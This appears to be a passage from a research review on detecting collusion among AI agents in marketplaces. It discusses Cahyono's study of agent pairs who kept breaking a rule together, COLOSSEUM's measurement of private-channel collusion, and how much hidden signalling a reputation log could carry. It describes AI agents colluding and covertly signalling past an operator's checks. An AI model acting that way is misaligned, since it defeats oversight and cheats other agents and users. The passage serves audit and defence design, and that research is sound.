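These agents broke a rule openly, without a hidden code, so the study is only indirect evidence about covert signalling. It covers one game, and Cahyono warns that it may overstate persistence because it includes only pairs that started colluding within ten episodes. Still, it gives the operator a reason to test agents that have traded on the old five-field log as well as new ones. If a pair of experienced agents used refusals as part of its code, that part would still work after the operator deleted the other fields. Wiping agents' memories was the most dependable remedy for a pair whose reward had stopped, but the operator can't do this to agents that belong to other people.

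The other dependable remedy in the study was to remove the original cause. The message limit had made the rule impossible to follow, and agents had learned together to ignore it. Cahyono lifted the limit so that agents could read the complete logs, and planted faulty work. Former colluders accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. Coarsening a log could create the same problem as the message limit. If the marketplace required buyers to confirm that a seller had translated before, and the operator then deleted the task label, honest agents could not trade without breaking the rule. The operator should withdraw any rule that depends on a deleted field.

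### Collusion in words and in actions

*COLOSSEUM*, the study that gave pairs of agents a private channel, is a useful model for the signalling half of the test because it measured what agents did as well as what they wrote. Nakamura and colleagues used cooperative tasks such as scheduling hospital patients, assigning software jobs and arranging meetings. They calculated each agent's regret, the reward it missed by not making its best choice given what the others did. A pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. A language model also read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. On 36 transcripts, its scores agreed with a human consensus about as well as an individual human's did.

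Across 19 models, with ten matched runs each, adding a private channel without any instruction to collude raised the conversation score by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on actions. Nakamura and colleagues found many cases of "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude and then didn't. A log operator who counted suspicious messages could therefore overestimate the damage.

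Ten runs are also too few to rule out an effect in any single model. In a follow-up with 50 pairs of runs on GPT-4.1-mini, the private channel raised the advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. The experimenters treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model after seeing that it had a large effect. Detecting an effect of this size, about 0.29 standard deviations, with 90% probability would take about 100 pairs of runs.

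The audit assumes that the auditor knows which agents belong to the coalition. A marketplace operator doesn't know this about its real agents, but it could train a pair of colluders itself and let them trade once with access to the log and once without. Comparing the pair's earnings would measure the harm directly, which a count of bits can't do.

None of the designs described so far comes with measurements of both reputation and hidden capacity on the same log. *COLOSSEUM* and *Sticky Collusion* measure collusion without a reputation system, and Tailor measures leakage against success at tasks. A limited search of preprints from March to October 2026 found new work on reputation but no paper that reports both measurements. In *Gossip Agents* (2026), for example, learning agents pass on opinions about third parties over a changing network, and this encourages cooperation in both of the games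 tested. None of the new studies appears to report how many hidden bits its reputation record could carry.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. A first joint test of the marketplace design would need about 12,400 sales for the decoder and just over 100 decisions to measure how agents respond to ratings. Nakamura and colleagues spent about $2,000 on all their experiments.
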